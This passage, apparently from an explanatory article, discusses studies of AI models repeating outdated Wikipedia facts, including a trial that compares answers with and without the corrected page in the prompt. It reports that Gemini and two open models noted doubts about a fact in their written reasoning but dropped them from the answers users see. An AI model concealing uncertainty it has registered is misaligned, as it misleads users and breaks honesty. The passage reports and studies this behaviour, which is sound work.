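Luo and colleagues found a more direct honesty problem in Google's Gemini and two open models, which flagged conflicts more often in their written reasoning than in the answers users see. If a model marks 1871 as doubtful in its reasoning but states it without qualification in its answer, correcting the article will fix that date, but only the developer can change the model's tendency to leave out such doubts.

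A trial can separate these faults by asking each question again with the corrected article in the prompt. Walters and colleagues did this for 50 sports claims. One open model, Gemma, endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page on its own and never when the page was in its prompt, so its search needed fixing. The much smaller Qwen3-8B still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt, so further edits to Wikipedia would not have helped it.
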